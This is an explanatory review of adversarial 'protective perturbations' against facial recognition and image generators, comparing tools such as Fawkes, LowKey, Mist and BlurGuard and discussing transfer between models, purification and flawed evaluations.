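# Do countermeasures against facial recognition carry over to other deep learning systems?

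## Protective perturbations and three meanings of carrying over

Facial recognition systems identify a face by comparing it with photographs of people the operator already knows. Many of those photographs come from the open internet. *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of tools against facial recognition, describes how the private company Clearview AI scraped more than three billion images and built a system that recognised hundreds of millions of people without their knowledge or consent. In response, researchers have built tools that let people alter their own photographs before posting them. The changes are meant to make the recognition system fail, but are small enough that friends still see the same picture.

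A protective perturbation is a small change that a person makes to their own data so that an unwanted model fails on it. The technique comes from computer security, where researchers study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes protection as the same technique with the roles exchanged, so that the person who alters the data is the defender and the operator of the model is the adversary. Researchers still write of "attacking" a recogniser when they mean protecting somebody from it.

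Facial recognition is one use of deep learning, the practice of fitting large neural networks to examples. Other networks imitate a painter's style, clone a voice from a short recording, transcribe speech, identify people by their fingerprints or their walk, and classify what people write. Whether a defence against one of these systems also works against the rest depends on what "carrying over" means. Understanding its different meanings requires knowing how a protective perturbation works.

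### From a face to a list of numbers

A recognition system first finds the face in a photograph and crops it. A neural network then turns the crop into a list of numbers called an embedding. The operator has already done this for everyone the system should recognise and keeps the embeddings, with names attached, in a reference database. For a new photograph, the system computes the embedding, finds the nearest one in the database, and returns the attached name if the two are close enough.

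*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes a Google system that represents each face as an embedding, a list of 128 numbers scaled so that their squares add up to 1. To compare two faces, the system subtracts one list from the other, squares the differences and adds them up. The result ranges from 0, for identical embeddings, to 4, for embeddings that point in opposite directions. In one illustration, with faces in varying poses and light, treating results below 1.1 as "close enough" separates pairs of the same person from pairs of different people.

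These distances mean something only because of how the network learned to produce them. Training proceeds by triplets: two photographs of one person, a and p, and one of somebody else, n. The training procedure adjusts the network until

‖E(a) − E(p)‖² + 0.2 < ‖E(a) − E(n)‖²

where E(a) is the embedding of photograph a and 0.2 is a safety margin. After enough triplets the network also gives usable embeddings for people who were not in the training set. That is why an operator can buy a finished network, as many do, and fill the database with whomever it likes.

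The system compares embeddings, not pictures, so someone who wants to avoid a match has to move the embedding past the threshold but can leave the picture looking much the same. Researchers were surprised that this is possible. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains it using only multiplication and addition. The simplest component of a network multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. Changing a pixel value by 0.007, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves it less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and each pixel value changes by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign, each change adds 0.00007 to the total. A colour image of 220 by 220 pixels has 145,200 values, so together the changes add about 10.

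Random changes of the same size have almost no effect, because their positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. In this example they would typically shift the total by about 0.03. Random noise is therefore the natural baseline for a protection, and an experiment that includes it has a noise control. Any effect the perturbation has beyond that of the noise comes from the choice of signs.

A real network stacks many such sums with non-linear steps between them. The simple account's main assumption is that the network still behaves almost linearly around a given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and contradicted it, finding that the networks were unusually non-linear in just the directions that adversarial perturbations take. The arithmetic still illustrates how many invisible changes can add up to a large one, but it doesn't fully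 explain why adversarial perturbations fool deep networks.

### The general recipe

Most protections in this field are variations on one optimisation problem, which Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, wrote down for photographs of faces:

choose d to maximise Dist(E(x + d), E(x)), with size(d) ≤ ε

Here x is the original photograph, d is the perturbation, E is the model that computes embeddings, and Dist is the distance between two embeddings. The distortion budget ε limits how large or noticeable the perturbation may be.

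No formula gives the best d for a deep network, so the software searches for it. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Applied to embeddings, it can start from faint random noise, because the distance has no slope to follow when d is exactly zero. The software computes the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the distance. It moves each pixel a small step in that direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats.

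How one measures the size of a perturbation matters a great deal. The simplest measure is the largest change to any single pixel. Shan and colleagues instead use an index of structural dissimilarity, which follows human perception more closely. With either measure, the budget represents how much image quality the user is willing to give up. Someone who posts a portrait on a professional website wants visitors to recognise them, so a perturbation that ruins the portrait is of no use to them.

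The method above is untargeted, meaning that it can move the embedding in any direction as long as it ends up far from the original. A targeted version uses a photograph of another person, x_T, and minimises Dist(E(x + d), E(x_T)), so that the altered face's embedding lands near the other person's. Few people who want to avoid recognition care whom the system takes them for, so the chosen person serves mainly to guide the search. The result is also harder to detect, because the embedding ends up where a real face might be instead of in an empty region that an operator could flag. However, if the photograph shows a real person in the operator's database, the system may attribute the user's movements to that person.

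### Surrogate models and target models

To compute a gradient, the software needs the inside of E: its structure and all its weights. The user of a protection tool hardly ever has these for the system they fear. They use a surrogate model instead, a model that they can download or train themselves, and hope that the result also works on the target model, the one that the protection is meant to disrupt. (The word "target" does double duty here. A target model is a system to disrupt, while a targeted perturbation steers any system towards a chosen output.)

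NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. White-box access means full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Black-box access means little or no knowledge, though the attacker can sometimes submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box access falls in between, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

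For a security engineer, the white-box test is the most severe, since a system that survives a fully informed attacker will probably survive the others. For protection, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the black-box test is the harder one. White-box access makes the protector's task as easy as possible, but users need protection that works without it. A photograph posted today may be processed by a recogniser that a company builds three years from now, and no tool can compute gradients through a model that doesn't exist yet.

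A perturbation computed on one model (the surrogate) may also work on another (the target), because models trained for similar tasks often share weaknesses. A common measure of this is the fooling rate. If P altered files fool the surrogate and Q of those also fool the target, the rate is Q/P. Gu and colleagues call it the most popular measure, but it doesn't show how well a tool protects its users. It excludes files that failed to fool the surrogate, so a tool can have a high fooling rate and still leave many of its users exposed.

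### Protection at use and protection at training

Perturbations also differ in when they act. In the simpler case, which NIST calls evasion, a trained model fails on the altered file itself, as when a recogniser finds no match for an altered photograph. In the other case, which NIST calls poisoning, the altered files go into the training data, and the resulting model later fails on unaltered files, such as a frame from a street camera.

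The reference database of a recognition system falls between the two. Adding a person to it requires no training, but the altered photograph stays in storage, and the system compares every later, unaltered photograph with it. Wenger and colleagues rightly treat this as a separate stage, because the demands on the user differ. Spoiling the network that computes embeddings would take a coordinated effort to alter a large share of its millions of training images. A person may be able to spoil their own database entry by altering only their own photographs, provided that not too many unaltered ones are already in circulation. Someone who alters only the photograph being examined need not worry about old photographs, but has to alter each new one.

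Training-time protection also changes the recipe, since the model that the protector wants to disrupt does not exist yet. One family of methods produces unlearnable examples, training data altered so that a model trained on it learns little of use. Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, set out the version for images, a problem with two nested minimisations:

min over θ of [ min over d of L(f_θ(x + d), y) ]

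The inner step looks for a perturbation d that makes the training error L as small as possible for the image x and its label y. The outer step trains the network, whose weights are θ, on the altered images. The low error protects the face because a network learns by correcting its errors. If the perturbation itself reveals the label, hardly any error remains from which the network could learn what the face looks like. An unaltered photograph later lacks the perturbation, so the network has no basis for identifying the face.

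### Three questions in one

One meaning of carrying over is transfer of the protected file, where a photograph altered to disrupt one face recogniser also disrupts a different model without further changes. *Location Matters* (2026) tests this for image generators that learn to depict a particular person. It uses the image encoder of one generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, as the surrogate for altering the photographs, then tests them on other generators and with other methods of teaching a generator a face.

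Carrying over can also mean transfer of the method, where running the same procedure again for another kind of system yields a working protection there. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Your Voice*, applied the procedure to voice conversion software, which takes the words from one recording and the voice from another. For the voice, this software relies on a speaker encoder, a network that turns speech into an embedding much as FaceNet does with faces. They put the speaker encoder in place of E and a spectrogram, a chart of a recording's frequencies over time, in place of x, then searched for a perturbation within a budget. The resulting perturbation is entirely new, and no photograph is involved.

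The third meaning concerns whether a weakness found in one setting also appears in another. A protector cannot change a perturbation after releasing the file, while the model's operator can take as long as it likes to respond. An operator who knows that protections exist and trains or processes data to overcome them is an adaptive opponent, and processing a protected file to remove its perturbation is purification. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) applies a single removal technique, unchanged, to eight image protections that differ in purpose and design. Similar protections exist for video, audio and text, but separate tests are needed to show whether they share the weaknesses found in image protections.

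The answers can differ. A method may work for voices even though no file is transferred from faces to voices, and a method that adapts easily to a new kind of data may keep its old weaknesses.

A protected file can transfer between two systems only if both accept that kind of file, which rules out most pairs. A face recogniser and an image generator both accept photographs, and a voice cloner and a speech recogniser both accept recordings, but a speech recogniser cannot process a portrait. Pixel perturbations cannot be applied to text either, because a word can only be kept or replaced, not changed very slightly like the brightness of a pixel. Li and colleagues give the example of "I love you", which a single substitution turns into "I the you". The gradient procedure also fails without small steps between words, so a protector of text has to search among replacement words and check that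 the meaning survives. Models trained on images together with text are a partial exception, since they accept photographs too. Where two systems share no file type, only the method can transfer and only known weaknesses can return.

People who want to protect their photographs care most about whether the same altered file also works against other systems. Once they post a photograph, they cannot withdraw it, and they do not know which models will process it. If the altered file disrupts both face recognisers and image generators, they need only one tool. Otherwise, they have to decide which misuse they fear more or keep the photograph offline.

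If the method transfers, a group that has built a protection for faces can reuse most of its work for voices and focus on choosing a good surrogate model and a sensible limit on how much to alter the sound. If known weaknesses return, the group can test for them before release, which is much better than learning of them from an attacker after thousands of people have posted their files.

The same findings also matter to operators. A company that scrapes data against people's wishes wants to know whether one purification step defeats every protection it is likely to meet. An operator with permission to use its data may still receive protected files by accident, and needs to know whether they will damage a model that the files' owners never meant to disrupt.

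## Face recognition: Fawkes and LowKey

Shan and colleagues released Fawkes in July 2020. It alters the photos that a face recognition system uses to learn what someone looks like, so that the system later fails to recognize them in unaltered photos.

### How Fawkes corrupts a model

The software first looks for a decoy, a person whose face the surrogate model represents very differently from the user's. It draws candidates at random from a public collection of labelled photographs and averages the embeddings of each candidate k into a centre, C_k. It then picks the candidate for whom

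min over x of Dist(E(x), C_k)

is largest, where x runs over all the user's photographs. Because of the minimum, the decoy has to be far from every one of the user's pictures, not just from most of them.

Next, the software pairs each photograph with a random picture of the decoy and runs the targeted search towards it for 1,000 steps. Each photograph gets its own perturbation, so an operator can't find one common pattern and subtract it. Finally, the user has to keep unaltered pictures offline and remove their name from photographs that friends have posted.

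Suppose an operator trains a model on the altered pictures of a user called Alice. The model learns to associate her name with a region near the decoy. The region where her real face belongs contains no pictures labeled with her name, so the model assigns it to whoever lies nearest, say Bella. When a camera photographs Alice, her embedding lands in that region and the system returns Bella's name. The operator's data need not include the decoy, but it must include someone other than Alice. Protection was 68% with only two people in the model and above 99% with more than six.

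Shan and colleagues measured protection as the share of a user's unaltered photographs that the operator's model misidentifies. They trained four embedding models, one for each combination of two network designs and two face datasets. When the user and operator used the same model, protection was 100%. When the models differed, protection was lower, because alterations that moved a photograph all the way to the decoy in one model's embeddings moved it only slightly in another's.

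Fawkes made the surrogate harder to fool by training it further on perturbed images until it reacted less to small changes. The theory was that perturbations that still affect such a model will also affect others. With these robust surrogates, protection was between 95% and 100% for every pairing of models, and 100% when the operator trained a recogniser from scratch.

Shan and colleagues tested commercial services with 82 photographs of one co-author. They altered 50, uploaded them under the co-author's name and queried each service with the other 32. With an ordinary surrogate, protection was 100% on Microsoft's Azure Face, 34% on Amazon's Rekognition and 0% on the Chinese service Face++. With a robust surrogate, it was 100% on all three. The Face++ results show that protection can depend heavily on the choice of surrogate, but a test on one person's face is weak evidence about how the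 three services perform in general.

Protection fell below 39% when more than 15% of a user's pictures in the training data were unaltered. Shan and colleagues therefore proposed a second account under another name. It holds pictures of somebody else, altered so that their embeddings are close to those of the user's real face, and the model may then give the second name to unaltered pictures of the user. This kept protection above 80% even when half of the user's pictures were unaltered, but it assumes that the user knows which embedding model the operator has. When the second account's pictures had to work against four possible models, average protection stayed above 65% as long as fewer than 31% of the user's pictures were unaltered.

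### How LowKey differs

Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, started from a different idea of the operator. Large recognition systems usually don't train on the people they look for, but search the reference database, also called the gallery, for the nearest neighbours of each new picture. No decoy is needed against such a system, since it is enough to push the gallery photographs away from where the real face belongs. LowKey looks for an altered picture x′ that maximises

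(1/2n) Σ [ ‖f_i(A(x)) − f_i(A(x′))‖² + ‖f_i(A(x)) − f_i(A(G(x′)))‖² ] / ‖f_i(A(x))‖ − α · LPIPS(x, x′)

The sum runs over n = 4 surrogate models f_i. A is the preprocessing before recognition, which finds the face, aligns it and resizes it to 112 by 112 pixels. G is a blur. LPIPS measures visible difference and is used as a penalty instead of a fixed limit.

Each part of the formula makes the perturbation less dependent on one particular system. For example, if an operator blurs pictures before recognising them, perturbations computed without the blur, G, mostly stop working, and the right person is among the 50 nearest matches for 65% to 79% of test photographs. Including G reduces that share to between 3% and 10%.

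Using several surrogates matters just as much. When Cherepanova and colleagues computed perturbations on a single 50-layer network, a 152-layer network of another design still ranked the right person in its top 50 for 53% of test photographs. When they used all four surrogates, this rate was at most 5.5% on each of eight networks. Four of the eight were the surrogates themselves, and the other four were held out. The held-out networks had rates of 2.4% to 4.2%, but they were smaller versions of the same designs, trained on the same faces, so the commercial services were the harder test.

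Cherepanova and colleagues also objected to how Shan and colleagues tested Fawkes. Shan and colleagues assumed an operator who trains a model on each person's pictures, and they mostly used ordinary image classifiers instead of networks built for faces. Their commercial test had a gallery of only 50 images. They measured only top-1 accuracy, which is how often the first name returned is correct, although police often work through a list of suspects.

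The objection to the small gallery is more that it makes the test unrealistic than that it makes the test too easy. Having few competing faces may even make protection harder, since LowKey did slightly worse on a second dataset, which its developers attributed to a smaller gallery. The objection to top-1 accuracy is more serious. On the eight networks, the correct name came first for 71% to 78% of the test photographs of Fawkes users, which looks like modest protection, but it was among the first 50 for about 97%, the same as for people with no protection.

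For its own test of commercial services, LowKey used FaceScrub, a collection of more than 100,000 photographs of 530 celebrities, and protected every gallery picture of 100 of the celebrities. On Amazon's service, it added a million pictures of other people. It ran the Fawkes developers' code at the strongest setting. The table shows how often each service still recognised the protected people.

| Protection | Amazon, top 1 | Amazon, top 50 | Microsoft, top 1 |
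|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

LowKey's own results were weaker on full-size photographs, the kind most people post. In a test with ten people, Amazon's service still listed the right person among its top 50 matches for 32.5% of queries at the strongest setting. The changes to the photographs are also visible, mostly as spots and altered skin texture. Raising the penalty α from 0.05 to 0.08 made them fainter but increased Amazon's top-50 rate from 2.4% to 17.2%. Cherepanova and colleagues suspect that nobody can fool the best recognisers without visible changes.

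### A fixed photograph against changing models

Both tools face an objection that better engineering may not overcome. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that the operator has the advantage of moving second. The perturbation is fixed when a picture is posted, but the operator can scrape the picture and try new models on it for as long as the face stays recognisable, which is easily ten years. The perturbation has to defeat every model the operator uses in that time, because a single model that resists it is enough. A better tool next year doesn't protect the old pictures, because the operator can ignore new ones and keep using those whose perturbations it has already defeated.

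They tested this on FaceScrub with one protected user at a time among 529 unprotected people and averaged the results over 20 users. The operator identified each test photograph by finding its nearest neighbour in the gallery.

An operator who knows nothing about these tools can still weaken their protection by moving to a newer model. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate of only one recogniser, its own surrogate. Version 1.0, released in April 2021, used a newer surrogate. It caused a 100% error rate on that model and also worked against several older ones, but it failed against MagFace, a recogniser published in March 2021, and against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general model trained on captioned images, that the researchers had adapted to faces. LowKey defeated MagFace, but the adapted CLIP misidentified only 16% of LowKey users' photographs, compared with roughly 8%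 for people in general. In an example on the project's code page, *Oblivious and adaptive "defenses" against poisoning attacks on facial recognition systems*, Fawkes protected one actor completely against its own surrogate but not at all against MagFace, while LowKey protected him completely against MagFace and in 24% of photographs against CLIP.

MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The tests on faces therefore show that Fawkes and LowKey fail on unfamiliar models, but are slightly weaker evidence that they would fail on future ones.

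An experiment on photographs of objects gives better evidence of the effect of time itself. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered pictures to fool four networks available in 2015. The networks' accuracy fell from 93% to 0%, where an answer counted as correct if any of five guesses was right. On the same altered pictures, a network from December 2015 scored 36% and one from 2020 scored 86%, against 97% on unaltered pictures. The rise was uneven, and some networks from 2019 scored 61%, but no later network did worse than the one from December 2015.

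Updating Fawkes doesn't restore the protection users have lost. When half of a user's pictures carried the original Fawkes perturbation and half carried the version 1.0 perturbation, the error rate on version 1.0's own surrogate model was 6%, not 100%.

An operator who knows about Fawkes and LowKey can train a recogniser to resist them without waiting, because anyone can run both tools. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues applied them to photographs of 265 celebrities and trained a recogniser to give altered and unaltered pictures of the same person the same name. Before this training, the model misidentified 55% to 77% of protected users' photographs and 8% of everyone else's. Afterwards, its error rate was no higher for protected users than for everyone else. On the code page, the error rate for the example actor after this training is 3% with either tool.

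They also trained a detector on the pictures of 25 people. It picked out altered pictures of 20 other people with 99.8% precision and missed only 0.2% of them. A detector trained only on Fawkes pictures was 99.4% accurate on LowKey's, so the two tools leave similar traces even though they compute their perturbations differently. A detector trained only on LowKey pictures was 72% accurate on Fawkes's. Detection is dangerous because the police might take an interest in people who try to avoid recognition.

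These experiments favour the operator in some ways, since all the faces were already aligned and of a fixed size, and only one person at a time used protection. Counting only the first match favours the user, as it did in the Fawkes tests. None of this affects the argument about the order of moves. With a nearest-neighbour search, a single unaltered photograph in the gallery was also enough to break the protection.

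### Does raising the cost still help?

Shan and colleagues called Fawkes a first step and never promised permanent protection. Wenger and colleagues, from the same group, concede that no existing tool strongly protects against systems that keep evolving. They still consider corrupting the reference database promising in the long run, but only if the corruption consistently reaches all of a person's pictures.

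The public case for Fawkes is the more modest claim that a countermeasure is worth having if it makes recognition harder, even if a determined operator can overcome it. UChicago News' *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software* quotes the view that Fawkes "resets the bar for mass surveillance". An article from the university's computer science department presents such tools as filling the gap between what the law allows and what people want.

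In the experiment by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, the retraining took 500 steps with 32 pictures each, starting from a robust network that the Fawkes developers had built themselves. An operator only has to do this once to recognise every user of the tool, and an operator who would have upgraded anyway does no extra work. Users, however, have to process every picture. On one graphics card, Cherepanova and colleagues measured an average of 54 seconds per photograph for Fawkes and 32 for LowKey. Users also have to put up with the visible marks.

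According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), the Fawkes developers reported in early 2021 that Microsoft's Azure showed signs of having been trained against their tool, and they released a patch. The patch could help only with new photographs. By May 2022 people had downloaded the program more than 840,000 times, and many of them will have posted pictures that carry the older perturbations.

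UChicago News also reports the more hopeful claim that a user's altered pictures will eventually outnumber the old ones, and that cloaking will then work as intended. This could hold if an operator trains a classifier on all the pictures, although even then Fawkes needed more than 85% of them to be altered to stay above 39% without a second account. The claim fails against a nearest-neighbour search, which needs only one good match.

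The argument from cost is stronger against weaker opponents and over shorter periods. A stalker with a downloaded recogniser may never retrain it, and somebody who needs to stay unrecognised for a few months may not care what a model can do in five years. The argument also depends on what the user would have done without the tool. Even weak protection helps people who would have posted their photographs anyway. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry about those who would have stayed offline but now post because they trust the tool. For these users, a small rise in the operator's costs doesn't make up for having put their photographs online.

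### Tools from 2025 and 2026

Many newer studies test whether a recogniser still matches an altered photograph to other pictures of the same person. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) presents FaceCloak, a tool that reduces the user's effort. A generator takes one photograph and produces a handful of synthetic pictures of the same face in different poses and lighting. The software then computes a single perturbation that works across all of them, and the user can add it to any later photograph without computing a new one.

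In one comparison, Yahn and colleagues used ArcFace, a widely used recogniser, as the surrogate. Across the other five target models (CosFace, SFace, MobileNet, SENet and IR50), protection ranged from 77.2% on CosFace to 96.9% on IR50, counting only the first match. Averaged over all six targets, including ArcFace, protection was 85.4% for the first match and 79.3% for the first five. This is good transfer between recognisers, and a user can get it from one photograph.

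*Flux-Guard* (2026) uses an image generator to alter the face, and held out two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun, for testing. It measured each service's average confidence that the altered photographs matched another, chosen person. This score can be high even when the service still matches a photograph to the person photographed, so it doesn't directly measure privacy.

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026), the most thorough recent check, suggests that many published figures are too high. It examines how the developers of thirteen tools from 2021 to 2026 tested them. The usual test uses four recognisers: IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace. Researchers compute the perturbation on three and test it on the fourth, repeating this until each has been held out. Results above 90% are common.

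Before cropping a face, a working system locates five landmarks on it, then turns and scales it to fit a standard template. Parlayıcı and colleagues found no tool published after 2021 that had been tested this way, among those whose test procedure they could establish. The tests gave the held-out model the whole photograph shrunk to its input size, or at best a box cut out around the face. In the dataset Parlayıcı and colleagues mainly used, a face is 1.28 times larger in a proper crop than in a shrunken photograph, so the system samples the perturbation at points it was not optimised for. Some perturbations are very sensitive to where they are sampled. Moving the sampling points by half a pixel of the shrunken image reduced one standard method's protection against IR152 by 55.5 percentage points.

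Parlayıcı and colleagues passed the same altered files through both procedures. They also added three newer recognisers that had not been used as surrogates for any of the perturbations: a ResNet-50 and a MobileFaceNet trained on the WebFace600K collection, and a ResNet-100 trained on Glint360K. The table shows protection for 1,000 photographs, first for a standard method that spreads its perturbation budget evenly over the picture and then for the group's earlier method, which concentrates it on the face.

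| Perturbation | Standard four, whole photograph | Standard four, aligned face | Newer three, whole photograph | Newer three, aligned face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even budget | 54.8% | 24.4% | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| Even budget, computed through alignment | 68.2% | 74.6% | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| Concentrated budget | 92.9% | 86.0% | 75.5% | 35.1% |
| Concentrated budget, computed through alignment | 95.9% | 98.2% | 93.0% | 83.9% |

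The even-budget perturbation gives almost no protection against the newer models once the face is aligned. Results on commercial services were similar. The whole-photograph test put protection at 72%, but actual protection was 13.1% on Face++ and 8.0% on Amazon's service. The aligned test had predicted 13.0% for Face++.

Computing the perturbation through the alignment step recovers most of the loss, as the table shows. LowKey's developers did this in 2021 and also tested LowKey against other photographs of the same person. Parlayıcı and colleagues credit LowKey for both practices, which later researchers mostly dropped.

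They also found an error in the thresholds that decide when two faces count as a match. Ten of the thirteen tools use the same four values, which date from 2021 and are meant to let through 1% of pairs of different people. On whole photographs they let through 2.3% to 5.4%. Thresholds that are too low make impersonation look easier than it is. With corrected values, the success rate of two older impersonation tools, AMT-GAN and DiffAM, fell from about 30% to about 14% in the group's own runs.

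All these tools produce a file that the user can't change after posting. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by putting the perturbation on the face itself, as patterns that vary in colour, shape and angle. In simulation, the patterns severely impaired all the recognisers tested, though to varying degrees, and the results with real people were promising. Wearers can switch to a new pattern when operators change their models, but the method protects only images taken while the pattern is worn, not photographs already online.

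## Image generators: protecting artwork and photographs

Image generators take the same files as face recognisers but produce new pictures instead of names. A stranger can use one to alter somebody's photograph with a typed instruction, or fine-tune it (train it a little further) on a handful of selfies until it depicts that person in scenes that never happened. Someone can also fine-tune a generator on an artist's work to imitate the artist's style. Researchers have mostly tested generators with perturbations made for generators. These experiments show whether the method carries over from recognition to generation, and whether a file protected against one generator disrupts another, but not what a photograph protected with Fawkes would do to an image generator.

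### How a latent diffusion model works

Most of the tools target latent diffusion models, the design behind Stable Diffusion and FLUX. In these models an encoder first compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent. The latent resembles a face embedding, except that a decoder can turn it back into a picture. The encoder of FLUX.1 Kontext, an image editor, shrinks a picture eightfold in each direction and keeps 16 numbers at each position (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026, *Copying as Defense*). A 512 by 512 pixel picture therefore goes from 786,432 colour values to 65,536 numbers.

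The other main component is the denoiser. During training, the software mixes the latent z of a picture with random noise n, and the denoiser has to predict the noise. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, give the training error, which in slightly changed notation is

‖n̂(z_τ, τ, c) − n‖², with z_τ = α_τ z + σ_τ n

Here n̂ is the denoiser's prediction, c is the caption, and α_τ and σ_τ set the proportions of picture and noise at step τ. To create a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a caption. The decoder then turns the result into pixels. An editor such as SDEdit instead adds some noise to an existing photograph and denoises it under a new caption. Fine-tuning on a person or a style continues the training with a few new pictures.

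### Which part each tool disturbs

PhotoGuard, a 2023 tool against unwanted editing, has two versions, which Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *BlurGuard*, describe. The cheaper one disturbs the encoder:

choose d to minimise ‖E(x + d) − z_target‖², with no pixel value changed by more than ε

E is now the generator's encoder, and z_target is the latent of another picture, such as a plain grey one. This is the targeted search from Fawkes with a different network. If it succeeds with a grey target, the generator starts its edit from something close to grey, whatever the photograph shows. The other version disrupts the denoising, which takes more computation because the gradient must also pass through the denoiser.

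Mist, also from 2023, attacks the encoder and the denoiser together. Its developers built it mainly to protect artists from imitation, but researchers also test it against photo editing.

Glaze and Nightshade interfere with the training of image generators. Glaze comes from the group that built Fawkes and works much like the Fawkes decoy. It shifts the features of an artist's picture towards those of another style, so that anyone who fine-tunes a generator on the altered pictures teaches it the wrong style. Nightshade attacks the link between words and pictures and, according to a University of Cambridge announcement, makes the model associate an artist's style with unrelated concepts. This damages the model itself, whereas Glaze only makes one artist harder to imitate. People have downloaded the two tools almost nine million times, according to the same announcement.

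### From diffusion models to other architectures

Some image generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs) rather than diffusion models. A GAN consists of a network that produces pictures and a second that learns to tell them from real ones. StarGAN, a GAN for editing faces, can change a person's hair colour in a single pass, without denoising. Anti-Forgery is designed to protect images against GANs.

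Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats*, tested Mist and Anti-Forgery on photographs of faces, using both kinds of editor. The diffusion editor was SDEdit with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their similarity score compares the edit of a protected photograph with the edit of the unprotected original, so a low score means the protection changed the result. They measured picture quality with IL-NIQE, where a higher score means worse quality. The last row shows their own method, ATFS.

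| Protection | SDEdit, similarity | SDEdit, quality score | StarGAN, similarity | StarGAN, quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 28.2 | 1.00 | 30.3 |
| Mist | 0.64 | 39.6 | 0.80 | 32.2 |
| Anti-Forgery | 0.75 | 33.8 | 0.55 | 42.5 |
| ATFS | 0.51 | 41.3 | 0.52 | 43.3 |

Zhang, Gao and colleagues conclude that Mist works on SDEdit but not on StarGAN, and that Anti-Forgery works on StarGAN but not on SDEdit. The similarity scores alone don't support this for Mist. SDEdit scores only 0.85 even without protection, probably because it adds new random noise on every run. Compared with the unprotected scores, Mist lowers similarity by almost the same amount on both models, 0.21 on SDEdit and 0.20 on StarGAN.

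The quality scores and example pictures are better evidence. Mist worsens the quality score by 11.5 points on SDEdit but by less than 2 on StarGAN, and in the examples StarGAN still changes the hair colour of a face protected with Mist. So Mist alters StarGAN's output without stopping the edit. Some of that change may just be the perturbation showing through, but the comparison lacks the noise control that would have settled this. Zhang, Gao and colleagues also state a perturbation budget of 6/255 for their own method but none for the two older ones.

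Mist did even worse on a third design, the VQ-VAE, which rebuilds a picture from a fixed set of learned pieces. The rebuilt pictures had a similarity of 0.92 with Mist and 0.77 with a perturbation computed directly on the VQ-VAE.

Adding the two editors' gradients to compute a single perturbation gave weaker protection against each editor than a perturbation made for that editor alone, with similarities of 0.68 on SDEdit and 0.65 on StarGAN. Zhang, Gao and colleagues attribute this to gradients that are nearly perpendicular. Such gradients don't cancel each other, but they have to share the same limit on the size of the perturbation. ATFS avoids the problem by choosing one striking target image, such as a pattern of stripes, and moving each model's representation of the photograph towards its representation of the target. It also scales the gradients to equal length so that neither model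 dominates.

ATFS outperforms both specialised tools on the systems they were designed for, and with a third of its budget it still reaches a similarity of 0.65 on SDEdit and 0.59 on StarGAN. However, it used both editors as surrogates when optimising the perturbations. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues extended the method to the VQ-VAE, they added its encoder to the optimisation and computed new perturbations. Their one test on a system left out of the optimisation used DreamBooth, a way of fine-tuning diffusion models, and they report only example pictures from it. The results show that one file can protect against several generators if the protector has all of them, but they don't establish whether it protects against a generator the protector doesn't have.

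### BlurGuard and the face-swapping test

Kim and colleagues tested their perturbations on unseen models. They had noticed that earlier protections mostly alter very fine detail, which natural pictures have little of, so ordinary processing easily removes the changes. Their method, BlurGuard, divides a picture into regions and blurs the perturbation by a different amount in each, which keeps the mix of coarse and fine detail close to that of the original. The perturbation could change each pixel value by at most 16/255 of the full range. To score a picture, they tried seven removal methods on it and used the result from the one that left the least protection.

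Kim and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to compute perturbations for 80 pictures of animals and objects, then tested them on three newer generators. The score, FID, measures the distance between the edits of protected pictures and the edits of unprotected ones. A higher score means a larger effect, but scores can't be compared across rows because each generator reacts differently. The last column shows BlurGuard's score when its perturbations were computed on the target model itself.

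| Target model | PhotoGuard | Mist | BlurGuard | BlurGuard computed on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 134.0 | 147.2 | 153.1 | 154.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 112.6 | 120.2 | 117.7 | 125.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 72.6 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 85.2 |

By this measure, BlurGuard loses only 1%, 6% and 13% of its effect when used against other models, even though Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX have a substantially different design. The older tools do nearly as well, and Mist does slightly better than BlurGuard on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

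There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Any small change to a photograph also changes the edit a little, so random noise would have a positive FID too, and Kim and colleagues don't report how large it would be. FID is also unreliable for small sets. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, by Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, replaced it for this reason in an experiment with 500 pictures, six times as many as Kim and colleagues used.

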